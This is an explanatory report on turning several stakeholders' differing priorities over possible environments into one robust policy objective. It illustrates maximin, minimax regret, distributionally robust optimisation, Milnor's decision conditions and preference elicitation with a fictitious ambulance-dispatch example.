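# Combining stakeholders' priorities over environments into one robust policy objective

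## One policy, several environments, several stakeholders

Robust policy design for several stakeholders means choosing one rule of action that must work in several possible settings, before knowing which one will occur. The stakeholders, who live with the result, may disagree about which settings matter most, how likely each one is, and how much to give up in good conditions for protection in bad ones. An organisation that wants a computer to search for the best rule, or that has to justify its choice in public, needs a single objective, which is a formula that gives every candidate rule one score. The formulas for protecting against bad conditions come from optimisation under uncertainty, a branch of applied mathematics. Many of the known limits on how well such a formula can serve people who disagree come from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into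 one decision.

Environmental planners call this predicament deep uncertainty. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a situation in which the people involved in a decision lack, or cannot agree on, a model of the system, a ranking of its outcomes by importance, or a forecast of outside conditions. Planners can then list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. The cause may be missing data or disagreement. More measurement helps when data are missing, but much less when two parties attach different importance to the same flood.

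### The ambulance example

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and only one policy goes into service. An environment is a setting in which that policy may have to work, such as a normal day or a storm. The performance of policy π in environment e, written J(π, e), is the expected result of following π in e, with higher values being better. This expected result is an average over chance events within the environment, such as which calls come in during a storm.

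In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) represent each environment as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which an action in one state earns a reward and leads to other states with given probabilities. The environments share the same states and actions but may differ in these probabilities and in the rewards. A policy assigns an action to every state, and its performance is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

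The rest of this report uses one example with fictitious figures. An ambulance service must adopt one of three candidate dispatch policies. It compares them in three environments by the percentage of calls that its crews reach in time.

| Policy | Normal day | Storm | Power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Three stakeholders agree on how to measure success but weight the environments differently. An environment weight is a number that can be read as either the environment's probability or its importance. For a normal day, a storm and a power failure, in that order, the first stakeholder's weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the second's are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the third's are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each stakeholder scores a policy by multiplying its performance in each environment by that environment's weight and adding the products. The first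 stakeholder's score for policy A is 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 81.

| Stakeholder | Main concern | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Normal day | 81 | 71.2 | 60 |
| Second | Storm | 57 | 68.8 | 60 |
| Third | Power failure | 46 | 54.4 | 60 |

Each of them prefers a different policy, although all three have read the same performance table and done the same arithmetic.

Any compromise between them should at least satisfy the Pareto principle, which says that if every stakeholder prefers one policy to another, the combined objective should rank that policy higher. The principle doesn't rank any of the three policies against each other here, because the stakeholders disagree about every pair. But if a fourth policy did worse than B in every environment, it would score lower than B on all three sets of weights, and an objective that ranked it above B would be faulty.

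Beyond that point, somebody has to choose the stakeholder weights, which set how much each stakeholder counts in the combined objective. The simplest choice is to count everyone equally. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of heart-transplant allocation, does this by taking the unweighted average of the stakeholders' own weights, though those weights apply to features of the outcome, not to environments.

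The example also assumes that the service can use only one policy. If dispatchers could recognise the environment in advance and switch, they would use A on normal days, B in storms and C in power failures, and most of the disagreement would disappear. Lutz and colleagues study an intermediate case, where an organisation prepares a few policies and picks one when it learns which environment it is in. A rescue team, for instance, may train for a handful of possible layouts of a disaster area and inspect the site before it sets out. In their experiments, going from one prepared policy to two brought the largest improvement and often removed nearly all the loss. It is therefore worth checking whether a second policy is practical before anyone negotiates over weights. Often it isn't, because crews have to learn the procedures, a regulator may have to approve each policy, and a storm can begin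 in the middle of a shift.

### Rules for caution

A weighted average can hide a very bad result. Policy A scores 81 under the first stakeholder's weights, even though crews following it reach only 40 percent of calls in time during a power failure. A robust criterion scores a policy with extra emphasis on the environments where it does badly.

The oldest such rules use no probabilities. Under maximin, the service chooses the policy whose worst performance is highest. The worst figures for A, B and C are 40, 50 and 60, so it adopts C. A policy's regret in an environment is the best performance available there minus the policy's own performance. Under minimax regret, the service chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The best available figures in the table are 90, 70 and 60, so the regrets are 0, 20 and 20 for A; 16, 0 and 10 for B; and 30, 10 and 0 for C. The largest regrets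 are 20, 16 and 30, so the service adopts B.

McPhail and colleagues, who trace maximin to Abraham Wald in 1950 and minimax regret to Leonard Savage in 1951, break such rules into three operations. An analyst converts the raw performance figures or leaves them alone, selects the environments that will count, and combines the remaining figures into one number. Maximin and minimax regret both keep only each policy's worst case. They pick different winners here because maximin uses the raw figures, while minimax regret first converts them to regret. Policy C looks safe on raw performance but has high regret because it gives up 30 points on a normal day.

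*User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) criticizes maximin for considering only the worst environment, which is usually a rare one, such as extreme weather for a self-driving car. The paper proposes a different criterion for reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial, error and reward. This criterion gives more weight to environments where the policy performs worse, and the user decides how steeply the weights rise. Equal weights produce the ordinary average, while putting all the weight on the worst environment produces maximin.

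Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) reaches a middle position by another route. It keeps probabilities without trusting any one set of them. The decision maker specifies an ambiguity set, with the symbol $\mathcal{P}$, which is the set of probability distributions over environments that he or she takes seriously. The task is then to choose the policy with the best expected performance under the worst distribution in that set:

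$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{e} p(e)\,J(\pi,e)$$

The sum in the formula is the expected performance of policy π when environment e has probability p(e). The minimum is the lowest value of that sum over all distributions in the set. The maximum is the highest value of that minimum over all policies. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) states the problem in this form. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) uses losses instead of performance and therefore minimises a maximum, but the problem is the same apart from the reversed signs.

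Suppose the ambulance service is confident that a power failure has probability 0.1, but knows only that the probability of a storm is between 0.1 and 0.7, with the normal day taking up the rest. Policy A's expected performance is 81 if the storm's probability is 0.1 and 57 if it is 0.7. B's falls only from 71.2 to 68.8, and C's stays at 60. The worst-case values are therefore 57, 68.8 and 60, so B is the best policy under DRO.

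How cautious the result is depends on the size of the ambiguity set. If the set holds a single distribution, DRO is ordinary maximisation of expected performance. If it holds every possible distribution, DRO is maximin, because the worst distribution for any policy puts all its probability on that policy's worst environment. Kuhn and colleagues criticise both extremes, because a decision based on one exact distribution can go badly wrong when the distribution is slightly off, and one based on the worst case alone can be too conservative to be useful. They report that the intermediate approach is usually credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

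Many people share the attitude behind DRO. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people choose to bet on either an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or one with an unknown mixture. Kuhn and colleagues note that many prefer the known urn, even though the odds on the other may be just as good or better.

### Where the task arises

The task arises most directly in robust control, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must keep performing well when their parameters vary. It also arises in reinforcement learning whenever a policy trained in a simulator has to run in a world that differs from the simulator. The Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people, is a current case in public planning. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) sets out how to run the river's two main reservoirs under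 uncertain future flow, after four years of talks in which the seven basin states reached no consensus on long-term rules. Developers who train one model for many groups of users face the same difficulty. In computer games, for example, You and colleagues observe that some users want an aggressive policy and others a defensive one.

None of these fields provides the whole procedure. For example, You et al. fit a policy to one user's preference at a time and do not address what to do when several users must share one policy.

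### The decisions in order

Turning the stakeholders' priorities into one objective takes six decisions. Each depends on the ones before it, although a bad result later can mean revisiting an earlier decision.

1. Environments and scale. Someone has to list the settings that count and fix how to measure performance in them. For the ambulance service these are the three columns of the table and the percentage of calls reached in time. Every later number rests on this choice, including the weights, which mean nothing until the stakeholders know what they are weighting.

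2. Each stakeholder's criterion. A stakeholder may be content with a weighted average, as in the example, or may want a more cautious rule. Agreement on the rule is no easier to get than agreement on the weights. Sunkara, Singh and Gold (2023), in *How Should Diverse Stakeholder Interests Shape Evaluations of Complex Water Resources Systems*, describe a large water-transfer project in southern India in which the variety of interests and attitudes to risk makes it hard to settle on any one measure of robustness. On the Colorado the obstacle is probability itself. The Bureau of Reclamation found no scientific consensus on how likely the various streamflow scenarios are, and it chose a method that needs no probabilities. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the draft plan, the test for each proposal is whether it meets separate goals for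 each resource across a broad range of flows.

3. The combination. The separate criteria become one objective, for instance by pooling the weights, merging the ambiguity sets or summing the scores. These methods can favour different policies even when they start from identical reports.

4. The checks. Before anyone relies on the objective, it should face some tests: whether it respects the Pareto principle, whether agreement among the stakeholders rests on shared reasons, whether one of them could gain by reporting false weights, and how badly the least satisfied of them fares. It is better to do this early. Once people know which policy a formula favours, they tend to judge the formula by the policy.

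5. The computation. With three candidates a pocket calculator is enough. In the setting of Lutz and colleagues, the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so a problem with four actions and ten states already has more than a million, and the search needs an algorithm.

6. The revision. Experience in service shows which environments occur and whether the performance figures were right, and the stakeholders may change their minds. The Colorado plan allows for this from the start. Its framework runs through 2036, but the operating rules inside it are to last about two years at a time unless the parties agree on something longer. The U.S. Department of the Interior, in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), announced the first set on 21 August 2026.

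## Choosing the list of environments and the scale of performance

Before the ambulance service asks anyone about priorities, it chooses which environments to list and which number to record for each policy in each environment. Either choice can change which policy ranks first, even if the policies, crews and calls stay the same.

### Splitting an environment

Suppose the service has no weights yet and counts every environment equally. Policy A then averages 60, B 64.7 and C 60, so the service would choose B. This is the Laplace rule, which treats the environments as equally probable when their probabilities are unknown and selects the policy with the highest average.

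An analyst now points out that normal days differ and replaces the single normal day with a weekday, a Saturday and a Sunday, which lengthens the list from three entries to five. Each policy performs almost identically on all three days, so each new column repeats the old figures of 90, 74 and 60.

| Policy | Average over three environments | Average over five environments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 72 |
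| B | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

A now wins, although there is no new information about the ambulances. Splitting the normal day raised its share of the total weight from one third to three fifths. Even splitting it in two would have been enough, because A would then average 67.5 and B 67. According to *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022), the most influential objection to the Laplace rule is that its results depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities.

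The first stakeholder, whose main concern is the normal day, gains from this split. The third stakeholder could respond by dividing the power failure into three, perhaps by district, and C would then lead B by 60 to 58.8. The second has no reason to split anything, since B wins on the original list. None of this requires bad faith, since a service with ten years of records on ordinary weeks and notes on two blackouts may list many ordinary environments simply because it has the data.

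Repeating an environment does not change the choice under maximin or minimax regret, because the repeated column contains no new worst figure. C still wins under maximin and B under minimax regret. However, a single unusual entry can change either choice. If somebody added an environment in which C reached 45 percent of calls and B at least 50, B would win under maximin, however unlikely that environment was. Relatedly, adding environments can never reduce the lowest maximum regret that a policy can achieve, which Lutz and colleagues use to shorten their computer search. In a negotiation, a party who adds extreme cases can therefore make the guaranteed result look worse but never better.

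The service can protect itself with a coverage rule that determines how environments are chosen for the list before anyone sees performance figures. The rule might allow only the normal day and one environment for each cause of disruption in the emergency plan. The service can also assign weights to categories instead of individual entries. If the normal day gets one third of the weight, its three versions get one ninth each, and A's average goes back to 60. Somebody still has to choose the categories. If the service combined the storm and the power failure into one "disruption" category with half the weight, A would beat B by 67.5 to 67. But all the stakeholders can follow an argument about whether storms and power failures are separate concerns, which isn't true of an argument about the number of columns in a spreadsheet.

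Gustafsson explains that if we skipped the categories and merged any environments in which all the candidates perform alike, the list would depend on which policies were being considered. A, B and C may each perform the same on Sundays as on weekdays, while a policy that relies on volunteer drivers would not. Counting every conceivable policy avoids that problem, but then almost any two situations would differ under some policy, and the list would probably become extremely long. He leaves open how the environments should be divided.

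### Raw performance, regret and rescaling

The choice of scale matters most for rules based on the worst case. In the ambulance example, such a rule picks C on raw performance but B on regret. Another option is to rescale each environment so that the worst candidate there scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Policy | Normal day | Storm | Power failure | Lowest rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
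| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.47 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Maximin on the rescaled figures leads to B.

Each scale contains an assumption about how to compare environments. With raw performance, the service assumes that reaching 50 percent of calls is equally bad on a normal day and in a storm. That is doubtful if storm calls are more often life-threatening, or if the public expects less in a storm. With regret, it assumes that falling ten points short of the best available policy is equally bad everywhere, and it doesn't penalize a policy for poor performance that no available policy could avoid. With rescaling, it assumes that the gap between the worst and best candidates matters equally in every environment, so that 30 points on a normal day are worth 20 in a storm. This is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend, since the size of the gap depends on which candidates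 someone proposed.

Raising every policy's performance equally in one environment can change the choice under raw performance but not under regret. Suppose volunteers reach a further 20 percent of calls during a power failure under every policy. The figures for that environment rise to 60, 70 and 80, and the worst figures for A, B and C become 50, 70 and 60. Maximin now selects B instead of C, while every regret stays the same. Someone who favours regret will say that the volunteers' help is no reason to switch, because it does not depend on the policy. Someone who favours raw performance can answer that power failures have become less dangerous, so the service should now worry more about storms. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether the service wants to guarantee a level of care or to limit avoidable losses.

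*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) notes that regret and raw performance always produce the same ranking under an ordinary weighted average. This is because each policy's average regret is the same number minus its average performance. In the example, that number is 73.3, the average of the best available figures, and the average regrets are 13.3, 8.7 and 13.3. The choice between regret and raw performance therefore matters only once the service adopts a robust criterion. Rescaling, however, can change the ranking even under a plain average. A and C tie at 60 on raw performance but average 0.33 and 0.5 after rescaling.

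### Regret depends on the menu

The menu is the set of policies under comparison. Suppose we add a policy D, which reaches 96 percent of calls on a normal day and none in a storm or a power failure. Nobody would choose D, but it raises the best available figure for the normal day from 90 to 96 percent, which adds six points to every other policy's regret on that day.

| Policy | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
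|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 16 | 22 |
| C | 30 | 36 |
| D | | 70 |

A now beats B because the extra six points on a normal day increase B's largest regret but not A's, which comes from the storm and the power failure. A supporter of A could therefore propose D just to make A win. Rescaling has the same weakness. With D included, A's lowest rescaled score is 0.67, against 0.39 for B.

Halpern and Leung give an example in which a delivery robot has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes and does not know whether one or ten are broken. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 either way, and opening the box to check first is worth 5,001 or −4,999. The largest regrets are 10,000 for carrying on, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so minimizing the largest regret means checking. If the robot can also take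 a gamble with twice the stakes of carrying on, these three regrets become 10,000, 20,000 and 14,999. The gamble's largest regret is 20,000, so it is not chosen, but adding it changes the choice from checking to carrying on.

One reason to let D count is that it shows 96 percent was possible on a normal day, so anyone who adopts B gives up more than the original table suggested. The objection is that this extra performance was available only by abandoning everyone in a storm.

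Minimax regret does meet a weaker requirement, which Halpern and Leung use as one of their axioms. A new option cannot change the ranking of the old ones if, in every environment, some old option does at least as well. A version of D that reached 90 percent on a normal day would therefore not have changed the ranking. A service that wants more protection can fix the benchmark in advance. Lutz and colleagues measure regret against the best performance any policy could achieve in an environment, whether or not that policy is on a shortlist. This prevents tactical proposals from changing the ranking, but D's performance can still affect it. If 96 percent is the most any policy can reach on a normal day, and the other two benchmarks stay at 70 and 60, then A beats B from the start.

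Distributionally robust optimisation on raw performance does not have this problem. Halpern and Leung, who call it by its economics name, maxmin expected utility, point out that adding new options never changes how it ranks the old ones. The problem returns if the service replaces raw performance with regret in the same formula.

### Conditions that no rule can meet together

John Milnor examined rules for making decisions without probabilities in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. He listed conditions that a sensible rule should meet, then worked out which rules meet them.

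Three of the rules are already familiar: Laplace's average, Wald's maximin and Savage's minimax regret. The fourth comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to a three-page note of February 1951. The decision maker chooses a degree of optimism α between 0 and 1 and scores each policy by

$$\alpha \times \text{best performance} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{worst performance}.$$

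With α at 0, this is maximin. In the ambulance example, C wins when α is below 0.4 and A wins when it is above. B never wins, because its strong result in a storm is neither its best nor its worst.

The table lists the conditions. The Hurwicz column applies when α is above 0. "Row" means a policy and "column" means an environment. The table includes both the full condition on new policies and the weaker form from the cupcake example.

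| Condition | Requirement | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all policies on a menu, without cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The labels and order of policies and environments don't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | A policy that does better in every environment ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A tiny change in the figures cannot reverse a strict preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
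| Linearity | Changing the unit or zero point of the whole table doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column duplication | Repeating an environment doesn't matter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same number to every policy in one environment doesn't matter | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding a policy doesn't change the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
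| Weaker row adjunction | The same, if the new policy is nowhere better than all the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | If two policies tie, a fifty-fifty mixture of them ranks no lower | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The failures in the middle of the table correspond to the split normal day, the volunteers and policy D. Convexity concerns hedging. Under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5, a policy that scores (100, 0, 0) and one that scores (0, 100, 0) both get 50, but tossing a coin between them gives an expected performance of (50, 50, 0), which gets only 25.

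No rule can meet every condition. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's theorem that only the Laplace rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, column linearity and row adjunction together, but the Laplace rule fails column duplication.

Policies A and C, which both total 180, show how the theorem works. Under symmetry, a policy ranks equally with any reordering of its figures. Row adjunction preserves that tie when other policies are added to the comparison, so each policy's figures can be sorted by size. Column linearity allows the same number to be subtracted from both policies' figures in any one position.

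| Step | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 90, 50, 40 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Sort from lowest to highest | 40, 50, 90 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Subtract the smaller figure in each position | 0, 0, 30 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 30 | 0, 10, 20 |
| Subtract again | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |

The two rows are now identical, so the rule must rank A and C equally. The same reasoning applies to any two policies with equal totals, and strong domination ranks policies with unequal totals. If the analyst splits the normal day into three, A totals 360 and C totals 300. The same conditions then rank A above C, and this change in ranking violates column duplication.

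Arrow and Hurwicz proved that a rule which satisfies column duplication, along with ordering, symmetry, row adjunction and a mild form of domination, can depend only on each policy's best and worst figures. Gustafsson uses this result to object to column duplication. His argument, put in ambulance figures, starts with two environments, a normal day and a disruption. Policy X scores (90, 40) and policy Y scores (40, 90), so they tie by symmetry. The analyst then splits the disruption into a storm and a power failure, with the same figures in each. X becomes (90, 40, 40) and Y becomes (40, 90, 90), and by column duplication they still tie. A third policy, Z, scores (90, 90, 40). These are Y's figures in another order, so Z ties with Y and therefore with X. Yet Z reaches 90 percent of calls in a storm, where X reaches 40 percent, and matches X in the other two environments.

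Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule must be sensitive to how people divide up the environments, so this sensitivity is not a special fault of the Laplace rule. He disagrees with the economist Ken Binmore, who counts column duplication among the indispensable conditions. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides from TU Delft, favours the Laplace rule on practical grounds. It treats row adjunction as particularly important, column linearity as less important and column duplication as unimportant. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* also gives up column duplication, but still allows for caution. It sorts each policy's figures and gives a fixed weight to each position. With 0.5 on the worst figure, 0.3 on the middle one and 0.2 on the best, A scores 53, B 60.8 and C 60, so B wins after all. If every weight is above zero, an improvement in any environment raises the score,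 and Z beats X.

The conflict is much less severe once the environments have weights. A weighted average satisfies column duplication as long as the copies split the original's weight, and it satisfies every other condition in the table except symmetry. Giving up symmetry is no loss here, since stakeholders who say that a storm matters more than a power failure have already rejected it. This is a good reason to ask for weights before looking for a rule that works without them.

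### Environments in the place of voters

These conditions resemble those that social choice theorists impose on voting and welfare rules. Maskin makes the resemblance exact by replacing each environment with a person, each policy with an option open to society, and the policy's performance in an environment with the option's value to that person.

| Choice across environments | Choice across people |
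|---|---|
| Symmetry | Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which view |
| A policy that is nowhere worse and somewhere better ranks higher | Strong Pareto principle |
| An environment in which all policies perform alike has no influence | A person who is indifferent between all options has no influence |
| Laplace rule | Adding up everyone's welfare |
| Maximin | Judging an option by the person it leaves worst off |

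The translation allows theorems from one field to be used in the other. Maskin converts a result about societies by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers into one about decisions under ignorance. Suppose a rule meets the three conditions at the top of the table, as well as ordering and row adjunction, and uses only the order of the figures. It can then take into account that 70 in a storm is better than 60 on a normal day, but not by how much. If there are enough distinct levels of performance, only two rules meet all these requirements. One compares the worst figures, then the second worst if those tie, and so on, which leads to C. The other starts from the best figures and leads to A. Comparing figures between a storm and a normal day corresponds to comparing two stakeholders' scales. Without any such comparison, Arrow's theorem on combining rankings applies to environments as much as to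 voters.

The parallel between environments and people does not hold for duplicates. Maskin regards column duplication as the condition that best captures complete ignorance, because dividing one state of the world into several should not affect a choice. Applied to people, the condition would mean that a thousand residents who want the same thing count no more than one, which hardly anyone would accept as a rule for a democracy. Sunday may be on the list twice only because of how the list was compiled, but each additional resident is another person who could be harmed if an ambulance does not arrive.

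Environments also differ from stakeholders in that only one environment occurs on a given day. Poor performance in a power failure may therefore never do any harm, whereas all the stakeholders live with whichever policy the service adopts. The service can learn from maintenance records that storms are more common than power failures, and should adjust the probabilities to match, but it can't learn from any record that the second stakeholder counts for more than the third.

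A service that gives each environment an equal vote therefore doesn't treat its stakeholders equally. People whose main concern fills three columns would have three votes, which is the advantage the first stakeholder gained when the normal day was split. To treat stakeholders equally, the service has to let each one divide a fixed total weight among the environments.

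## From one stakeholder's priorities to a robust criterion

Once the ambulance service has settled the environments and the scale, it can ask each stakeholder for priorities. The first stakeholder gives the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). These weights are not enough to score a policy, because the right formula depends on why a stakeholder gives an environment a high weight, and people do so for different reasons.

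### Three meanings of a priority

Someone who calls storms a priority may mean that storms are likely, or that results in storms matter more, perhaps because calls during storms are more often life-threatening. Or they may be cautious, wanting bad results to count extra wherever they occur and expecting them to occur in storms. Weather records can correct a mistaken view of how likely storms are, but not a value judgement about how much results in storms matter. Caution is an attitude to risk and has no fixed connection with storms. If a policy did worst on normal days, a cautious person would give those days extra weight when judging it.

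A weighted average cannot separate likelihood from importance. If environment e has probability p(e), and each percentage point there has importance s(e), the average depends only on the product p(e) × s(e). The first stakeholder may choose weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 because they believe that storms and power failures each happen on 10 percent of days and that all calls matter equally, or because they believe that each happens on only 2 percent of days and that calls on those days matter six times as much. In the second case, the products are 0.96, 0.12 and 0.12, which give the same weights when rescaled to add up to 1.

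New information should change a weight that reflects only probability differently from one that also reflects importance. Suppose storms have a weight of 0.1, and records show that they occur on 4 percent of days. A person who meant the weight as pure probability should cut it to 0.04, while a person who had assumed 2 percent and sixfold importance should raise it to about 0.18.

The service can separate the three meanings by holding two of them fixed while it asks about the third.

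| Meaning | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How many of the next 1,000 days will bring a storm? | The answer changes when the stakeholder hears how serious storm calls are |
| Importance | Crews could reach ten more calls in every hundred on one stormy day. How many more would they have to reach on one normal day to do as much good? | The answer changes with the weather forecast |
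| Caution | All calls are equally serious. Is it better to reach 60 percent every day, or 90 percent on half the days and 30 percent on the other half? | The answer changes when the bad days get a different name |

Both options in the last question average 60 percent, so a preference for the steady service suggests caution. But the stakeholder may instead think that going from 30 to 60 percent does more good than going from 60 to 90. Asking the stakeholder which level lies halfway in value between 30 and 90 tests this explanation, and an answer of 60 rules it out.

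### Two recent elicitation studies

Two studies from 2026 show how such interviews work in practice. Both concern kinds of outcome, such as survival or cost, but the same questions can be asked about environments, because in either case people weigh the columns of a table.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) showed respondents two possible overall results of a transplant system, each described by six figures, including the life years gained per donor, the survival rate on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. Respondents chose one or answered "too close to call". Earlier studies had often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends, because people must judge the mechanism instead of the results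 they want from it. The ambulance service should likewise ask stakeholders to compare 90, 50 and 40 percent with 74, 70 and 50 percent, and let the policy designers decide where to park the ambulances.

Each answer rules out some weights. Compared with B, policy A gains 16 points on a normal day, loses 20 in a storm and loses 10 in a power failure. If the first stakeholder prefers A, the weights must satisfy

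$$16\,w_{\text{normal}} > 20\,w_{\text{storm}} + 10\,w_{\text{failure}},$$

so the normal day's weight must be above 0.38. The algorithm in the heart study chooses comparisons that shrink the range of remaining weights quickly, then switches to a slower method that guarantees a given accuracy.

The 26 respondents, recruited through academic communities, needed about 40 comparisons each, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten more as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80 percent without the "too close to call" replies. On average, respondents put 0.37 of their weight on life years gained, 0.28 on waiting-list survival and only 0.04 on distance. The researchers left out people who quit early, on average after about eight questions, so the figures describe people willing to finish a long survey.

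Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed people with a stake in the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum. Sixteen people helped to name the objectives. Twelve of them returned for a second interview about preferences, and since two answered jointly, the study has eleven sets of answers. The interviewers used three types of question:

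- For the weights, they used the swing method. A stakeholder imagines that every objective is at its worst level, says which one they would raise to its best level first, and rates the other improvements against that one.
- To find out how the value of an improvement depends on the starting point, they asked for halfway points, as in the check on caution above.
- To find out whether a strong result on one objective can make up for a weak result on another, they described hypothetical alternatives and asked whether these were equally good.

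Most stakeholders valued an improvement more when performance was poor to begin with, and they largely rejected the idea of simply adding up weighted scores. The researchers therefore combined the scores with a weighted power mean,

$$\Big(\sum_j w_j\,v_j^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $v_j$ is the value of the result on objective j. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and lower values of γ make weak results harder to offset. The study used γ = 0.2. In the ambulance example with equal weights, that would break the tie between A and C, since A would fall from 60 to 57.1 while C stayed at 60.

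A swing weight measures the value of the whole improvement from worst to best performance in an environment, which is 30 points on a normal day and 20 in a storm. A stakeholder who rates these two improvements equally therefore gives each point in a storm one and a half times the weight of a point on a normal day. The service must divide each swing weight by the size of the improvement before multiplying it by raw performance.

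The two studies' results on weighted sums seem to conflict. In the heart study, among the 13 people who explained their answers in writing, a weighted sum predicted answers with 82.3 percent accuracy, compared with at most 79.2 percent for language models that were also given the explanations. In the energy study, people rejected weighted sums when interviewers asked about compensation directly. Both results can be right, because a weighted sum may predict most choices between random alternatives even if people dislike what it implies in extreme cases. The heart study also did not test it against a formula that allows less compensation. With 26 and 11 participants, the studies are too small to establish what people in general want. The ambulance service should ask its own stakeholders about compensation, because a stakeholder who doesn't accept that good normal days can make up for a disastrous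 power failure needs one of the robust criteria below.

### Weighted regret and its false twin

Suppose the first stakeholder's weights express importance, and this stakeholder wants to limit the most serious avoidable loss. Weighted minimax regret multiplies the regret in each environment by that environment's weight and chooses the policy whose largest product is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{e}\ w(e)\,\big[J^*(e)-J(\pi,e)\big]$$

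Here $J^*(e)$ is the best performance available in environment e. Policy A has regrets of 0, 20 and 20, which become 0, 2 and 2 after weighting. The largest weighted regrets are 2 for A, 12.8 for B and 24 for C, so the rule selects A. It selects B with the second stakeholder's weights and C with the third's.

A very similar formula gives an absurd result. It applies the weights to performance and looks for the policy with the highest minimum:

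$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{e}\ w(e)\,J(\pi,e)$$

| Policy | Normal day | Storm | Power failure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 59.2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 48 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C wins, although this stakeholder cares most about normal days and C is the worst policy on a normal day. The low weights on storms and power failures made those products small, so they determined the minimum. The less the stakeholder cares about an environment, the more that environment influences the choice. If any weight were zero, all three policies would tie at zero.

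This happens because zero means different things on the two scales. Multiplying a number by a small weight moves it towards zero. With regret, this makes an environment's problems look smaller, as it should, but with performance it makes it look as if crews reach almost nobody there. The weights work on any scale where zero is ideal. If the service measured the percentage of calls missed and minimised the largest weighted figure, the scores would be 8, 20.8 and 32, and A would win again.

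### Forecasts with unequal credibility

A stakeholder may also have several forecasts and trust some more than others. An ordinary ambiguity set doesn't allow for this, because every distribution is either fully in or fully out. Halpern and Leung give each distribution p a weight $c_p$ between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. Their rule, minimax weighted expected regret, chooses the policy with the lowest value of

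$$\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ c_p \sum_e p(e)\,\big[J^*(e)-J(\pi,e)\big].$$

Suppose the first stakeholder fully trusts the forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) but has also seen a forecast of a stormy year, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

| Policy | Expected regret, usual forecast | Expected regret, stormy forecast | Score if the stormy forecast has weight 1 | Score if it has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
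| B | 13.8 | 5.2 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| C | 25 | 12 | 25 | 25 |

B wins when both forecasts have full weight, but A wins if the stormy forecast's weight falls below about 0.86, for example to one half. At zero weight, the rule gives the same ranking as the ordinary average under the usual forecast. Weighted minimax regret is another special case, with one "forecast" per environment that treats that environment as certain. Each forecast's credibility weight is its environment's weight divided by the largest environment weight.

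The stakeholder keeps the two forecasts separate and judges each policy by its largest credibility-weighted regret. The credibility weights are not probabilities that the forecasts are right. If they were, the stakeholder could average the two forecasts into one and return to an ordinary weighted average. The weights can change as evidence comes in.

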